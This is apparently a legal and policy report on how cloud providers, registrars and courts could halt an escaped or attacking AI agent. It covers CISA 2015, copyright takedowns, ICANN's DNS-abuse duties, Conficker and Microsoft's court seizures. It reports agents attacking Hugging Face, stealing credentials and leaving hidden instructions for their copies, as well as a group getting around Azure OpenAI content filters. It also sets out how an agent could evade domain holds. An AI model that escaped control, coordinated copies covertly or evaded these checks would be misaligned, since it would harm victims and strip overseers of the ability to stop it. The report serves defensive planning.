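Even when a cutoff meets the whole definition, the act permits it but gives the provider no immunity from lawsuits over it. The United States Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over monitoring systems and over sharing or receiving threat information. It does not mention operating defensive measures. The law firm WilmerHale, in *CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), reads it the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists "implementing protective actions" among the protected activities, but the statute's text does not support that summary.

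The permission still has some value because it applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". According to Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law*, this phrase removed the risk of lawsuits under the federal Wiretap Act and similar state laws. The two departments' guidance confirms that the permission applies even where the immunity does not. A customer claiming that blocking its traffic violated a state computer-crime law would therefore have a weak case.

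A customer who claimed breach of contract would be in a much better position. Under the United States Code's *Construction and preemption*, nothing in the act overrides a contract or terms of service. CoreWeave's promise not to suspend OpenAI, for example, remains binding however dangerous the agent is, unless another rule of law excuses CoreWeave. It is also uncertain whether CoreWeave could rely on the act to inspect OpenAI's data in breach of the contract. The immunity for monitoring is broad, but OpenAI would argue that Congress expressly preserved its contractual rights in the same clause.

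The act is more useful before the cutoff, while providers are investigating. It would have protected Modal if Modal had monitored outgoing connections from its own machines in July 2026. It would also have protected Hugging Face if Hugging Face had sent other companies the network name of the attacking server or the name of the storage account that held stolen credentials. Before sharing information, a company must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. It could probably leave in the name on an account used for the attack, but it would have to remove the names of patients in a stolen hospital file.

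The act also addresses part of Heim and colleagues' antitrust concern about cloud companies exchanging customer information. Competitors may share threat information and help each other investigate or mitigate an attack, but they may not exchange customer lists or organize a boycott. Two cloud providers can therefore warn each other about an agent, but each should decide for itself whether to suspend the account. The act does not require a provider that receives a warning to do anything about it.

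### A law with six days left

As of December 5, 2026, the act is in force, but it expires on December 11. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. It has since lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress then renewed it until September 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026), and a stopgap funding bill extended it for the current ten weeks (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

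*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that only the House version of the annual defense bill includes a ten-year extension of the law. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal without new limits on officials' contacts with social media companies.

A lapse does not undo protection for what companies did beforehand, but it leaves new monitoring and sharing uncovered. Companies responding to an emergency that began on December 10 could therefore lose protection for new activity on the second day. The practical effect is uncertain. WilmerHale reported in 2025 that some congressional staff expected sharing to fall by as much as 80% if the law expired. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call in *Cyber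 information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. His observation is better evidence than the forecast, but the gaps so far were short and companies could expect Congress to end them. Daniel also thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would still like Congress to update them.

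### Copyright takedowns

American copyright law has the kind of protection a provider would want in an AI emergency. Under Section 512(g) of the Copyright Act, an online service is not liable "to any person for any claim" over its good-faith removal of apparently infringing material or activity, even if a court later finds no infringement. The protection covers contract claims, and the word "activity" leaves less room to argue about whether a running program counts as "material."

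In return, the customer can contest a removal. When a host removes a customer's material after a copyright owner's notice, it must promptly tell the customer, who can send a counter-notice. The host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the copyright owner goes to court first. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice can be liable for the damage it causes.

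This protection covers an AI workload only if someone claims that it infringes copyright. A developer whose model had copied itself to a stranger's cloud account might send the host a notice claiming copyright in the model and the software around it. The claim could easily fail, because courts have not settled whether anyone can own copyright in a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. American law also protects only works with a human author, which weakens the claim if AI wrote much of the software. The host would still be protected if it relied on the notice in good faith. But a notice would not help against a customer running a model under a valid license, however much harm the model was doing.

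### Reading and disclosing customers' data

The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications and cloud companies may reveal about their customers. But a provider may give customers' messages and records to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. This exception would cover an agent disabling a hospital's equipment but probably not one emptying bank accounts, for which the provider would need the customer's consent, a warrant or another exception.

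The rules for telling other companies are looser in one respect. A provider may generally give a private company records such as an account holder's name, even without an emergency, as long as it does not reveal the contents of communications. It may reveal contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. So a cloud provider could tell OpenAI at once which account was holding OpenAI's stolen files, though the provider's own privacy policy might forbid this. To send copies of the files, it would need a further justification, such as protecting its own rights or property.

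The Wiretap Act, which covers intercepting communications in transit, has a similar exception. A provider's staff may intercept traffic in the normal course of their work when this is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. Both acts also give a defense to companies that rely in good faith on a court order or legal authorization.

These laws do not protect the cutoff itself. They cover reading and disclosing communications, and a provider can block an address or switch off a machine without doing either. They help the provider gather evidence and call the authorities, but for the cutoff it must rely on its contract.

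### Article 7 of the Digital Services Act

A host in the EU can lose its protection from liability if it leaves up illegal content that it knows about, so companies worried that searching for such content could count against them. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a provider does not lose this protection solely because it voluntarily investigates or removes illegal content in good faith and diligently. A host that finds illegal content this way knows about it, so it has to act to keep its protection.

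Illegal content includes any information that breaks EU or national law, either by itself or through the activity it relates to. An agent's attack tools and stolen passwords probably qualify. A dangerous but lawful model does not, so Article 7 would not protect a provider that stopped one.

The larger limitation is that Article 7 covers only claims by people whom the content harmed. If a customer claims that the provider broke the contract by suspending a harmless workload, the outcome depends on the contract and national law. In the earlier calculation, Article 7 stops a voluntary search from increasing *h*, the provider's share of the harm to victims, but does not change *c*, its cost for a mistaken suspension.

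### Acting under an order

A provider that obeys a government order can have much stronger protection than one that acts on its own judgment. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, nobody is liable for damages caused by complying with an order, even if a court later declares the order invalid. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, protects people who comply in good faith with instructions issued under it. The Stored Communications Act and the Wiretap Act bar lawsuits against companies for giving assistance required by a court order.

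Legal protection is less certain for companies that voluntarily help the government. A companion part of the 2015 legislation set up a system that filters traffic to and from federal agencies. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 2029* bars lawsuits against companies that assist the Secretary of Homeland Security with this system under an agreement, but this does not authorize an internet provider to break its agreement with a customer without the customer's consent.

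A provider is in the worst legal position when the government asks informally. If an FBI agent calls a cloud company and asks it to stop a machine, the company has no order to rely on. The call may also help the customer argue that the suspension did not meet Section 230's requirement that it be "voluntarily taken". A cautious lawyer would tell the company to ask for a written order, and the AI agent could keep running until the order arrived.

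The table compares these laws. Its last column concerns a customer who sues for breach of contract after a mistaken suspension.

| Law | Protected act | Does it cover halting an AI workload? | Does it defeat the contract claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230(c)(2) | Restricting material the provider considers objectionable | Probably for hosted files; uncertain for a running machine | Uncertain |
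| 2015 act: monitoring and sharing | Watching systems and exchanging threat information | No, only the steps before it | No for the suspension; uncertain for monitoring |
| 2015 act: defensive measures | Countering a cybersecurity threat; permission only, no immunity | Often for blocking attack traffic; doubtful for disabling or deleting | No |
| Section 512(g) | Removing apparently infringing material or activity | Only after a copyright claim or clear signs of infringement | Yes, if the provider follows any required counter-notice procedure |
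| Stored Communications Act and Wiretap Act | Certain disclosures and interceptions | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 7 | Voluntary searches for illegal content and its removal | Only if the content is illegal, and only against victims' claims | No |
| Defense Production Act and International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Complying with a government order | Yes, if an order under the act requires it | Generally yes |

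## Suspending domain names through registrars and registries

Cloud companies mostly decide for themselves whether to cut off a customer. Registrars and registries have less choice over names with generic endings such as .com and .org, because their contracts have required them since 2024 to act promptly against certain kinds of attack. But suspending a name affects an AI system only if the system or the people it deals with rely on that name.

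### What happens when a name goes on hold

When someone types in a web address, their computer asks a resolver, a lookup server that their internet provider often runs, for the matching numerical address. The resolver first asks the registry which name servers hold the records for that name, and the registry answers from a published list called the zone. The resolver then asks one of those name servers for the numerical address.

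A hold takes the name out of the zone. A registrar sets one with the code clientHold and a registry with serverHold, and the registry's codes take precedence, according to *EPP Status Codes*, a guide for domain owners from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. A registry can therefore suspend a name when the registrar refuses to, and the registrar cannot undo it. A registrar can also lock a suspended name against transfer. Otherwise the owner could move it to another registrar, as the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer did when GoDaddy dropped it in 2017.

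After the hold, the name keeps working for some users because resolvers store its address for a period that the name's owner chooses. If the period is five minutes, all stored copies expire within five minutes of the hold. If it is one day, and many resolvers stored the address at random times during the day before the hold, 96% of the copies are still in use after one hour and 50% after 12 hours.

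Even if resolvers cache the address for only five minutes, the name may keep working longer for some users. Resolvers also cache the list of name servers for the domain, often for a day or two, and some will keep querying those servers directly for a fresh address. A registrar that runs the customer's name servers can prevent this by deleting the address from them. Lifting a mistaken hold also takes time to have effect, because resolvers cache the answer that a name does not exist.

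A server can still be reached at its numerical address after its domain name is suspended. People rarely know that address, but an AI agent can store it. An agent may also not need its own domain. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked largely through other people's sites and accounts. Registrars and registries cannot suspend a single page or subdomain, so suspending the domain of Hugging Face, the victim, would have taken its entire site offline to remove a few datasets that it could have deleted itself.

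### The duty to act

According to ICANN's *Advisory* on the contract changes that took effect on April 5, 2024, a registrar with "actionable evidence" that a domain name is being used for DNS abuse must promptly take reasonably necessary steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. A registry must either act itself or send the evidence to the registrar. Evidence is actionable if it is enough to reasonably decide whether the abuse is happening. For a fake login page, a screenshot and the full web address might be enough.

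ICANN sets no deadline for acting "promptly" because cases differ too much. In one of its examples, a registrar suspends a five-day-old name that imitates a bank within two business days of the report. In another, a registry acts against a botnet within six hours of confirming the abuse. These times are only illustrations, and ICANN expects faster action when people face imminent harm. Two business days is slow for an AI emergency. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on a Thursday and lost access the following Monday. A registrar that took two business days could have received a report on the first morning and acted only as the attack ended.

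The duty does not always require suspension. Attackers often hack an innocent owner's website and add their own pages, and suspending the domain would take the owner offline too. ICANN gives the example of a car dealership whose franchisee's subdomain hosts a phishing page. The registrar tells the dealership to remove the page by a certain date and does not suspend the domain. An AI agent that hijacked established websites instead of registering new names would benefit from this caution.

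### Does an escaped AI system count as DNS abuse?

DNS abuse covers only five harms. The definitions below are shortened from ICANN's, and the examples apply them to AI agents.

| Harm | Definition | What would probably fit | What probably would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Malicious software that runs on a device without the user's consent | A site that installs copies of an agent on visitors' computers | An agent on a machine that its operator rents for it |
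| Botnets | Infected computers under a remote attacker's control | A name that infected computers contact for an agent's orders | Copies that coordinate on lawfully rented machines |
| Phishing | Tricking people into revealing sensitive information | A fake bank login page that an agent built | A site that openly gives dangerous advice |
| Pharming | Redirecting people to fraudulent sites without their knowledge | An agent that alters a bank's records to send customers to a copy | An agent that breaks into the bank directly |
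| Spam | Bulk email that delivers one of the other four | Mass emails that link to an agent's malware | Mass emails that spread propaganda |

The definitions seem to cover a program acting against its operator's wishes. Some mention an "attacker" or "malicious" software, so a registrar could question whether such a program qualifies, but they otherwise describe what happens to the victim, and a fake login page steals passwords whether a person or an agent made it.

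The larger gap is that a model's escape is not one of the five harms that count as DNS abuse. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server and sells a lawful translation service from its own web address. Its developer may urgently want it stopped, but the domain name is not being used for DNS abuse. Neither is the name of a site where a model helps visitors design a pathogen. The registrar could suspend either name if its own terms allowed it, but ICANN would not require it to.

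An agent that attacks other networks over direct connections also falls outside the duty if no domain name plays a part in the attack.

### Trusted notifiers

For harms outside the five, some registries rely on trusted notifiers, which are organizations whose expertise a registry has accepted in advance and whose reports it handles faster than a stranger's. Donuts, a large registry company, made an early agreement of this kind with the American film industry's trade association in 2016 to deal with piracy sites. Registries can also rely on trusted sources for evidence of the five harms.

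An AI developer or a government AI institute would be a natural candidate. A registrar's abuse staff can recognize a fake bank page, but they are unlikely to be able to tell whether the model behind a website has escaped. The developer might be able to show them that it has. But the developer might also have commercial reasons to report a competitor, or a customer with a valid license to run its model, so the registry would still need some evidence and would need to hear the domain owner's side soon afterwards.

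ICANN might not supervise a trusted-notifier program. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee that represents governments at ICANN, lists such programs among the possible efforts outside ICANN's remit. The registry and the notifier would therefore have to write their own rules on evidence, appeals and liability, preferably before an emergency.

### How well enforcement works

According to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations in the first two years of the new duties and resolved more than 480. The investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 domain names, or roughly 50 per investigation.

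Between July 2025 and June 2026, ICANN closed about 14,000 complaints about how registrars handle abuse reports, 97% of them as invalid. ICANN checks whether a complaint falls within its contracts and whether the registrar did its duty, not whether the name was used for an attack, so the figure doesn't measure how often suspensions are mistaken. It does suggest that a genuine warning about an AI agent could get lost among unusable ones. In CENTR's *ICANN85 abuse policy discussions expected to move at light speed*, registrars also report a large volume of abuse reports too incomplete to act on.

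None of these figures measures how quickly registrars and registries suspended names or how many innocent owners lost theirs. ICANN's board has acknowledged that its compliance staff see only the cases that reach them. The board points to another source, NetBeacon, an institute that collects abuse reports and measures the median time registrars take to respond.

A registrar can ignore its duties for a long time before it loses its accreditation. In 2025 ICANN sent breach notices to two registrars for failing to deal with DNS abuse. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that ICANN ended the accreditation of another registrar, Trustname, on August 27, 2026, after months of trying to make it act on phishing reports. In an emergency it would make more sense to bypass the registrar and ask the registry for a serverHold. If the registry declined,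 the victim could seek a court order, as Microsoft has repeatedly done against malware operators.

The GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic endings, is now working on how to deal with attackers who own many names. Its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) notes that a registrar currently has to examine only the reported name, so an attacker can lose that name and carry on with the others. The August proposal would make the registrar also check the same customer's other names, again "promptly", although some working group members wanted a precise timeline. It exempts hacked names, since their owners are victims. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* reports broad support, along with requests for safeguards so that a weak connection between two names does not count against a legitimate owner.

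An AI agent could avoid these checks by spreading its names over several registrars, because the proposal does not require registrars to coordinate. A second planned policy may matter more. It would add safeguards before new customers get unrestricted access to automated tools for registering names in bulk, which an agent could use as easily as any other software. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a June 2026 briefing, says the GNSO has postponed this work until the first policy is further along. The briefing also describes a NetBeacon proposal, separate from both policies, to let owners challenge mistaken suspensions.

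### Conficker and 50,000 names a day

The largest test of domain blocking so far involved Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer) that researchers discovered in late 2008. It infected millions of machines. Each infected machine regularly calculated a list of domain names from the date and tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's creators could calculate the same list, register one of the names and use it to send those instructions.

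According to the Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010), early versions of the Conficker worm tried 250 domain names a day under eight endings. Researchers worked out the formula that generated the names and registered them first. Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009) says that covering both early versions meant buying 500 names a day, which cost thousands of dollars a day with no foreseeable end.

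They had good reason not to give up. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* describes how the security company FireEye had spent several weeks registering the domain names used by another botnet, Srizbi, until the cost became too high. A day after FireEye stopped, someone else registered the names and the botnet was sending spam again.

On March 4, 2009, researchers found a new version of Conficker. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains starting on April 1. That is 1.5 million names a month, far too many to buy, so ICANN staff asked the registries to register or block the names themselves. Afilias, which ran several top-level domains, said in the InternetNews article *Conficker* that it had already blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to pass a million within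 the year.

The registries had to block almost every name. Blocking 99.9% would still have left the authors 50 to choose from every day. The new version also did not depend on names alone. In April 2009 the authors sent an update directly from one infected computer to another, which no registry could prevent.

Country-code registries were particularly difficult to work with. SecurityWeek counts 103 country codes among the new version's endings and notes that their registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN. Local laws sometimes hindered blocking. Country-code registries have similar technical controls. Nominet, which runs .uk, uses both hold codes, as its *Locks* and *EPP status reason product paper* show. But ICANN's 2024 duties do not apply to country codes, and the owner of a .uk or .fr name is subject to that registry's own rules. This matters for AI because many AI companies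 use .ai, the country code of Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean.

### Permission to break the contract

Conficker also showed that a registry that blocks or creates thousands of names may be breaching its contract with ICANN, which ordinarily does not let a registry create names for itself. ICANN's *Expedited Registry Security Request Process Posted* (2009) announced a solution on October 1, allowing a registry facing a present or imminent security incident to request a waiver, a temporary exemption from particular terms of the contract. ICANN (2022) says registries have often used the process with law enforcement against botnets, some with hundreds of thousands of infected devices.

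ICANN opened the process to registrars in August 2021 and renamed it the Security Response Waiver. *Security Response Waiver (SRW) Requests for Registrars* commits ICANN to answering within 15 days of receiving all the information, or sooner if the registrar needs the waiver before it can act. Fifteen days would be too slow in an emergency, but a registrar that must act immediately can request a waiver afterward.

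The waiver excuses a company only from its obligations to ICANN, so a customer could still sue over a mistaken suspension. Most single suspensions do not need the waiver, because an ordinary hold does not break the contract with ICANN. It would be useful mainly if an AI system used very large numbers of domain names, as Conficker did.

### When a hold would slow an AI system

Suspending a domain name works best against a system that relies on strangers finding it, such as a phishing site or a service that sells an escaped model's work. The operator can register another name within minutes for a few dollars, but then has to attract visitors again.

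A hold can also separate copies of an agent that meet at a fixed domain name. In that case a registry could do better with a sinkhole, which points the name at a server the defenders control. Unlike a hold, a sinkhole shows the defenders the IP address of every copy that tries to connect, so they can tell each cloud provider which machine to isolate. ICANN's *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats* recommends the same technique for identifying the victims of malware.

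Registries would find it much harder to block an AI agent's domain names in advance than to block Conficker's. In ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026), a session on malware that generates its own domain names, a speaker describes a response that starts by working out the formula, so that registries know which names to expect and when. Conficker had such a formula because millions of simple programs had to produce the same list without communicating. An AI agent can make up a name on the spot and leave it for its copies in a public dataset or a text-sharing post, as OpenAI's agents did with their instructions. The registry would learn of the name only after the agent had started using it.

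A hold does almost nothing against an agent that attacks outward from a rented machine. The registrar may still help if the agent registered a name, because it had to pay and log in from somewhere. If the same payment card or login IP address appears in a cloud company's records, it could lead investigators to the machine.

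## Microsoft's use of civil courts to seize malicious infrastructure

When a host or registrar refuses to act, or its contract forbids it, a victim can ask a court to order the cutoff. Lawyers and investigators in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit use civil lawsuits to take over criminals' domain names and servers. According to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026), the unit has filed about 40 cases since 2008. Most of its targets spread malware or stole passwords, but some recent ones also relied on AI.

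### From a sealed complaint to a cutoff

Criminals who learned of the lawsuit early could move to new servers before the judge ruled. Microsoft therefore files its complaint under seal, out of public view, and asks for an ex parte order, which a judge grants after hearing only the requesting party. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a public notice to defendants, lists the filings in a recent case in a federal court in Miami about two malware programs, one that gets attackers into computers and one that steals passwords.

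| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| June 10 | Microsoft sues five unnamed defendants and asks the court to seal the case |
| June 11 | The judge seals it, grants a temporary restraining order and lets Microsoft demand evidence early |
| June 23 | Microsoft asks the judge to unseal the case and modify the order |
| June 24 | Microsoft publishes the papers, which gives the defendants 21 days to respond |
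| June 25 | The judge issues a modified restraining order |
| July 7 | The judge grants a preliminary injunction |

The judge ruled one day after the filing. A 2020 case against a phishing group was just as quick, with a complaint dated June 30 and an order on July 1, according to Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme*.

A restraining order issued without notice to the defendants normally lasts no more than 14 days, though the judge can extend it. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. The defendants may oppose the injunction, but criminals who want to stay anonymous have good reason not to, and the court can then rule against them by default.

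The defendants would ignore an order to stop, so the important instructions go to other companies. In the Miami case, Microsoft asked for an order requiring registries and registrars to transfer the domains to Microsoft or disable them, to block any changes, and to preserve related material. Once Microsoft controls a domain, it can direct the domain's traffic to a server called a sinkhole and identify the infected computers that connect. Microsoft says it identified more than 18,000 victims' computers this way or by related means in the first two weeks of the Miami operation.

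Microsoft needs its own legal claim before a judge can issue an order. It usually relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, because criminals often copy the company's logos and login pages. In the Miami case, it added a claim under a law against organized crime, which let it treat the two programs' separate developers as one conspiracy.

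A registry has usually done nothing wrong, so the judge also needs a legal basis for ordering it to help. The All Writs Act provides one by letting federal courts issue orders that make their other decisions effective. The *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia cites the act alongside the hacking and trademark laws. The Supreme Court relied on the act in 1977 to make a telephone company help the FBI record dialed numbers.

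### Waledac, the first case

Microsoft first used a civil court to seize malicious infrastructure in February 2010. Its target was Waledac, a botnet of hundreds of thousands of infected computers that sent spam. Hotmail alone received about 651 million connection attempts from the botnet in less than three weeks, according to Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* (2010).

On February 22, a federal judge in Virginia ordered 277 domains cut off. CRN's *Microsoft Takes Down 277 Waledac Botnet Domains* reports that the order went to Verisign, the registry for .com and .net, and that the domains were probably hosted in China. The judge had little power over hosts there, but could easily order Verisign to cut off all the .com domains at once.

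By Wednesday, Microsoft had reported cutting off most of the infected computers from their controllers. The cutoff therefore came at most about two days after the judge's order, although Microsoft's announcement does not give the date of its complaint. The investigation and legal planning beforehand took months.

The order did not clean the infected machines, and it could not cut off all of their communications. Waledac's computers, like Conficker's, also passed instructions directly to each other, so Microsoft had to use other technical measures. A similar order would have the same limitation against copies of an AI agent that communicate directly.

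### How the No-IP seizure went wrong

In 2014 Microsoft used the method against No-IP, a legitimate company that gives people a fixed name for a computer whose numerical address keeps changing, such as a home server or security camera. Each customer gets a subdomain of a domain that No-IP owns. Some customers were using theirs to control malware, which Microsoft had detected more than 7.4 million times in a year.

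Microsoft sued two foreign nationals and No-IP's owner, Vitalwerks, on June 19, according to Boscovich, a lawyer in its Digital Crimes Unit. *Microsoft Seized No-IP Domains, Millions dynamic DNS users affected* (Paganini, 2014) reports that a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft temporary control of 23 of No-IP's domains on June 26. Four days later, Microsoft took over the domains without warning No-IP.

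Microsoft planned to block only the malicious subdomains and have its name servers answer requests for innocent ones as usual, but The Register (2014) reports that customers started losing service almost immediately. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* says the takeover disrupted nearly 5 million names and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices, while The Register reports up to 4 million disabled systems. Even the lowest of these figures is far larger than the number affected by any mistaken cloud-provider suspension described earlier.

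Microsoft began returning the domains after two days. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users came back online after nearly a week. Microsoft and Vitalwerks had reached a confidential settlement by July 9, and Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly taken part. Microsoft later won $750,000 from the two individuals, according to *Microsoft Gets $750,000 in Malware Suit* (Courthouse News).

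A hearing with both sides might have prevented the failure. According to court papers quoted on the SANS Internet Storm Center site, Microsoft told the judge that Vitalwerks would "suffer no harm" because it had no known income from its free service. No-IP says paying customers used the seized domains too. Its engineers could also have told the judge how much traffic Microsoft's servers would have to handle.

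No-IP's innocent customers had little protection either. Federal rules generally require a plaintiff to post security for a restraining order, but the security covers harm to the parties in the case, and the customers were not parties. A cloud platform that unknowingly hosts an AI agent would be in much the same position as No-IP, with thousands of other customers who might go offline.

### Is this police work?

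The No-IP seizure drew criticism beyond its technical failure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called Microsoft's legal theory "dangerous" and criticized the lack of notice to Vitalwerks or its users, though it acknowledged that the action took down two nasty botnets. A critic on the SANS site complained that Microsoft took weeks to deal with abuse on its own cloud. The broader worry is that a company with commercial interests is choosing whom to investigate and whose property to seize, which is normally the job of the police.

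The usual defense of these seizures is that a judge has to approve them. Microsoft must submit evidence and show a legal basis, and the people affected can challenge the order afterwards, which defendants occasionally do. According to SDNY Blog, two alleged botnet operators in a similar case brought by Google got an initial default set aside after arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over them. The judge eventually ruled against them by default.

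This reply is convincing about who has final authority but less convincing about mistakes. A judge can tell whether the law permits a seizure, but usually has to rely on the plaintiff's description of its technical effects. When the owner of the infrastructure is not a suspect, the judge could hear from the owner in a closed session before signing the order. That would add hours or a day, less than the time Microsoft waited to use the No-IP order.

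### Storm-2139 and stolen access to AI

The first of these cases to center on an AI service involved a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected access keys that Microsoft's customers had exposed and used them to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program that let people request images and tried to get around the content filters, and a relay server that attached a stolen key to each request and passed it to Microsoft. The group resold this access, and its users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

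Microsoft discovered the abuse in late July 2024. It says the group would have kept using the stolen accounts beyond September if Microsoft had not invalidated and replaced the keys. Microsoft did not sue until December, so it cut off this access without the court's help. Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the court's order let Microsoft seize a website essential to the operation, which would help it gather evidence and find more of the group's infrastructure.

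The evidence helped Microsoft identify four of the unnamed defendants, and in February 2025 it named them as people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members of the network began to blame each other once the case became public. Some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others, and some posted the lawyers' personal details online.

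The complaint also shows how much work it can take to fit AI misuse into existing law. The service tags each image with data that identifies its source and includes Microsoft's trademark, so Microsoft claimed that the harmful images falsely suggested its approval. To sue foreigners in Virginia, Microsoft pointed out that the group used an Amazon server there and web addresses ending in .org and .net, whose registries are both in Reston, Virginia.

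### Lumma, RaccoonO365 and the 2026 cases

The 2025 actions were much larger. Hundreds of criminals used Lumma, a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports more than 394,000 Windows devices infected with Lumma between March and May 2025. That May, Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 domains and redirected more than 1,300 to Microsoft's sinkholes. The partners included the US Department of Justice, Europol and several registries.

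RaccoonO365 sold kits for imitating Microsoft's login pages. Its customers had stolen at least 5,000 sets of credentials in 94 countries since July 2024, and its operators had begun offering an AI feature for running larger campaigns. Microsoft (2025) announced in September that it had seized 338 websites linked to the service under an order from a federal court in New York. Police in Nigeria made arrests in the case in December.

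These seizures are hard to make permanent. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that criminals who lose one tool often move to another, as some did to the phishing service Tycoon 2FA. Microsoft and its partners then seized Tycoon 2FA's domains too, and Microsoft argues that repeated disruption still raises criminals' costs. According to Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024), sellers of fraudulent Microsoft accounts violated the first injunction against them, and Microsoft had to get a second one in July 2024.

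In some cases a court-appointed monitor stays involved for years so that Microsoft can quickly take down replacement infrastructure. This arrangement would be useful against an AI agent that can register a new domain or rent a new machine in minutes. An order covering only a fixed list of addresses could be out of date before anyone carried it out.

Microsoft's case against EvilTokens comes closest to an AI emergency of all its 2026 cases. EvilTokens was a subscription service with a chatbot that searched victims' email for payments and trusted contacts, suggested frauds and drafted the messages. It launched in February, and Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) reports that on September 15, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more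 than 175 other domains under a federal court order. British police arrested two men three days later.

*Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped with the operation and that EvilTokens used several companies' models. But EvilTokens was a tool that about 1,000 criminals chose to use, not an agent that had escaped its operator. Microsoft had given the police information about the administrators in August, at least two weeks before the seizure. That delay may have improved coordination of the takedown, but an AI emergency may not allow a similar delay.

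### What an order could do in an AI emergency

A court order is most useful when a provider could stop an agent but is afraid to, or has promised not to. A provider that obeys a valid order has a strong defense if a customer sues for breach of contract. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows a suspension when an injunction expressly requires one. A hospital under attack could therefore get a judge to order a suspension that CoreWeave has no right to make on its own.

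Court orders can reach the machines an agent runs on as well as its domain names. In May 2026 Microsoft acted against Fox Tempest, a service that disguised malware as legitimate software. Piracy Monitor's *Fox Tempest malware-signing service taken down by Microsoft* reports that Microsoft took the service's website and hundreds of its virtual machines offline.

Proving a legal wrong would be harder if an AI agent acted against its operator's wishes. The hacking claim that Microsoft brought against Storm-2139 requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Courts do not treat an AI system as a person who can be sued, and its operator could say that nobody intended the break-in. A victim could claim negligence instead, but the usual remedy is compensation, and a judge might hesitate to order an emergency shutdown on that basis. A victim that doesn't yet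 know an AI is responsible can sue unnamed attackers, as Microsoft does, and a judge would probably treat the case as ordinary hacking.

The plaintiff also has to show an injury of its own or the threat of one. Microsoft usually can because its products and customers are often targets. When it lacks a claim, it can bring in a co-plaintiff that has one. In 2024, the owner of the ONNX trademark joined Microsoft's case against a phishing operation that used the name, according to Crowell & Moring (2024), which represented both plaintiffs. But if an escaped model has not yet harmed anyone, there may be no victim who can sue. The model's developer might claim that someone stole its software, though that is difficult to argue if the model copied itself.

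Finally, the court needs power over the company that has to act. RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to fraudsters, used a British host. According to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*, Microsoft needed separate orders in Florida and the UK in January 2026, and the UK case was its first major civil action outside the United States. Euronews reports that German and other European police also seized servers. Stopping an AI agent with copies in five countries might require a separate legal team in each, and the last copy would keep running until the slowest court acted.

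If Hugging Face had sued on July 13, 2026, the day it cut off the agents, even a one-day ruling would have come too late to protect it. But it could have asked for early access to evidence, which the judge in the Miami case granted on the second day. A court order could have made Modal and the storage service hand over their connection records. The account names would not have identified the attacker, because the accounts belonged to innocent customers, but the network addresses might have led to OpenAI, whose agents kept running until July 19.

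## Cloudflare's terminations of Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

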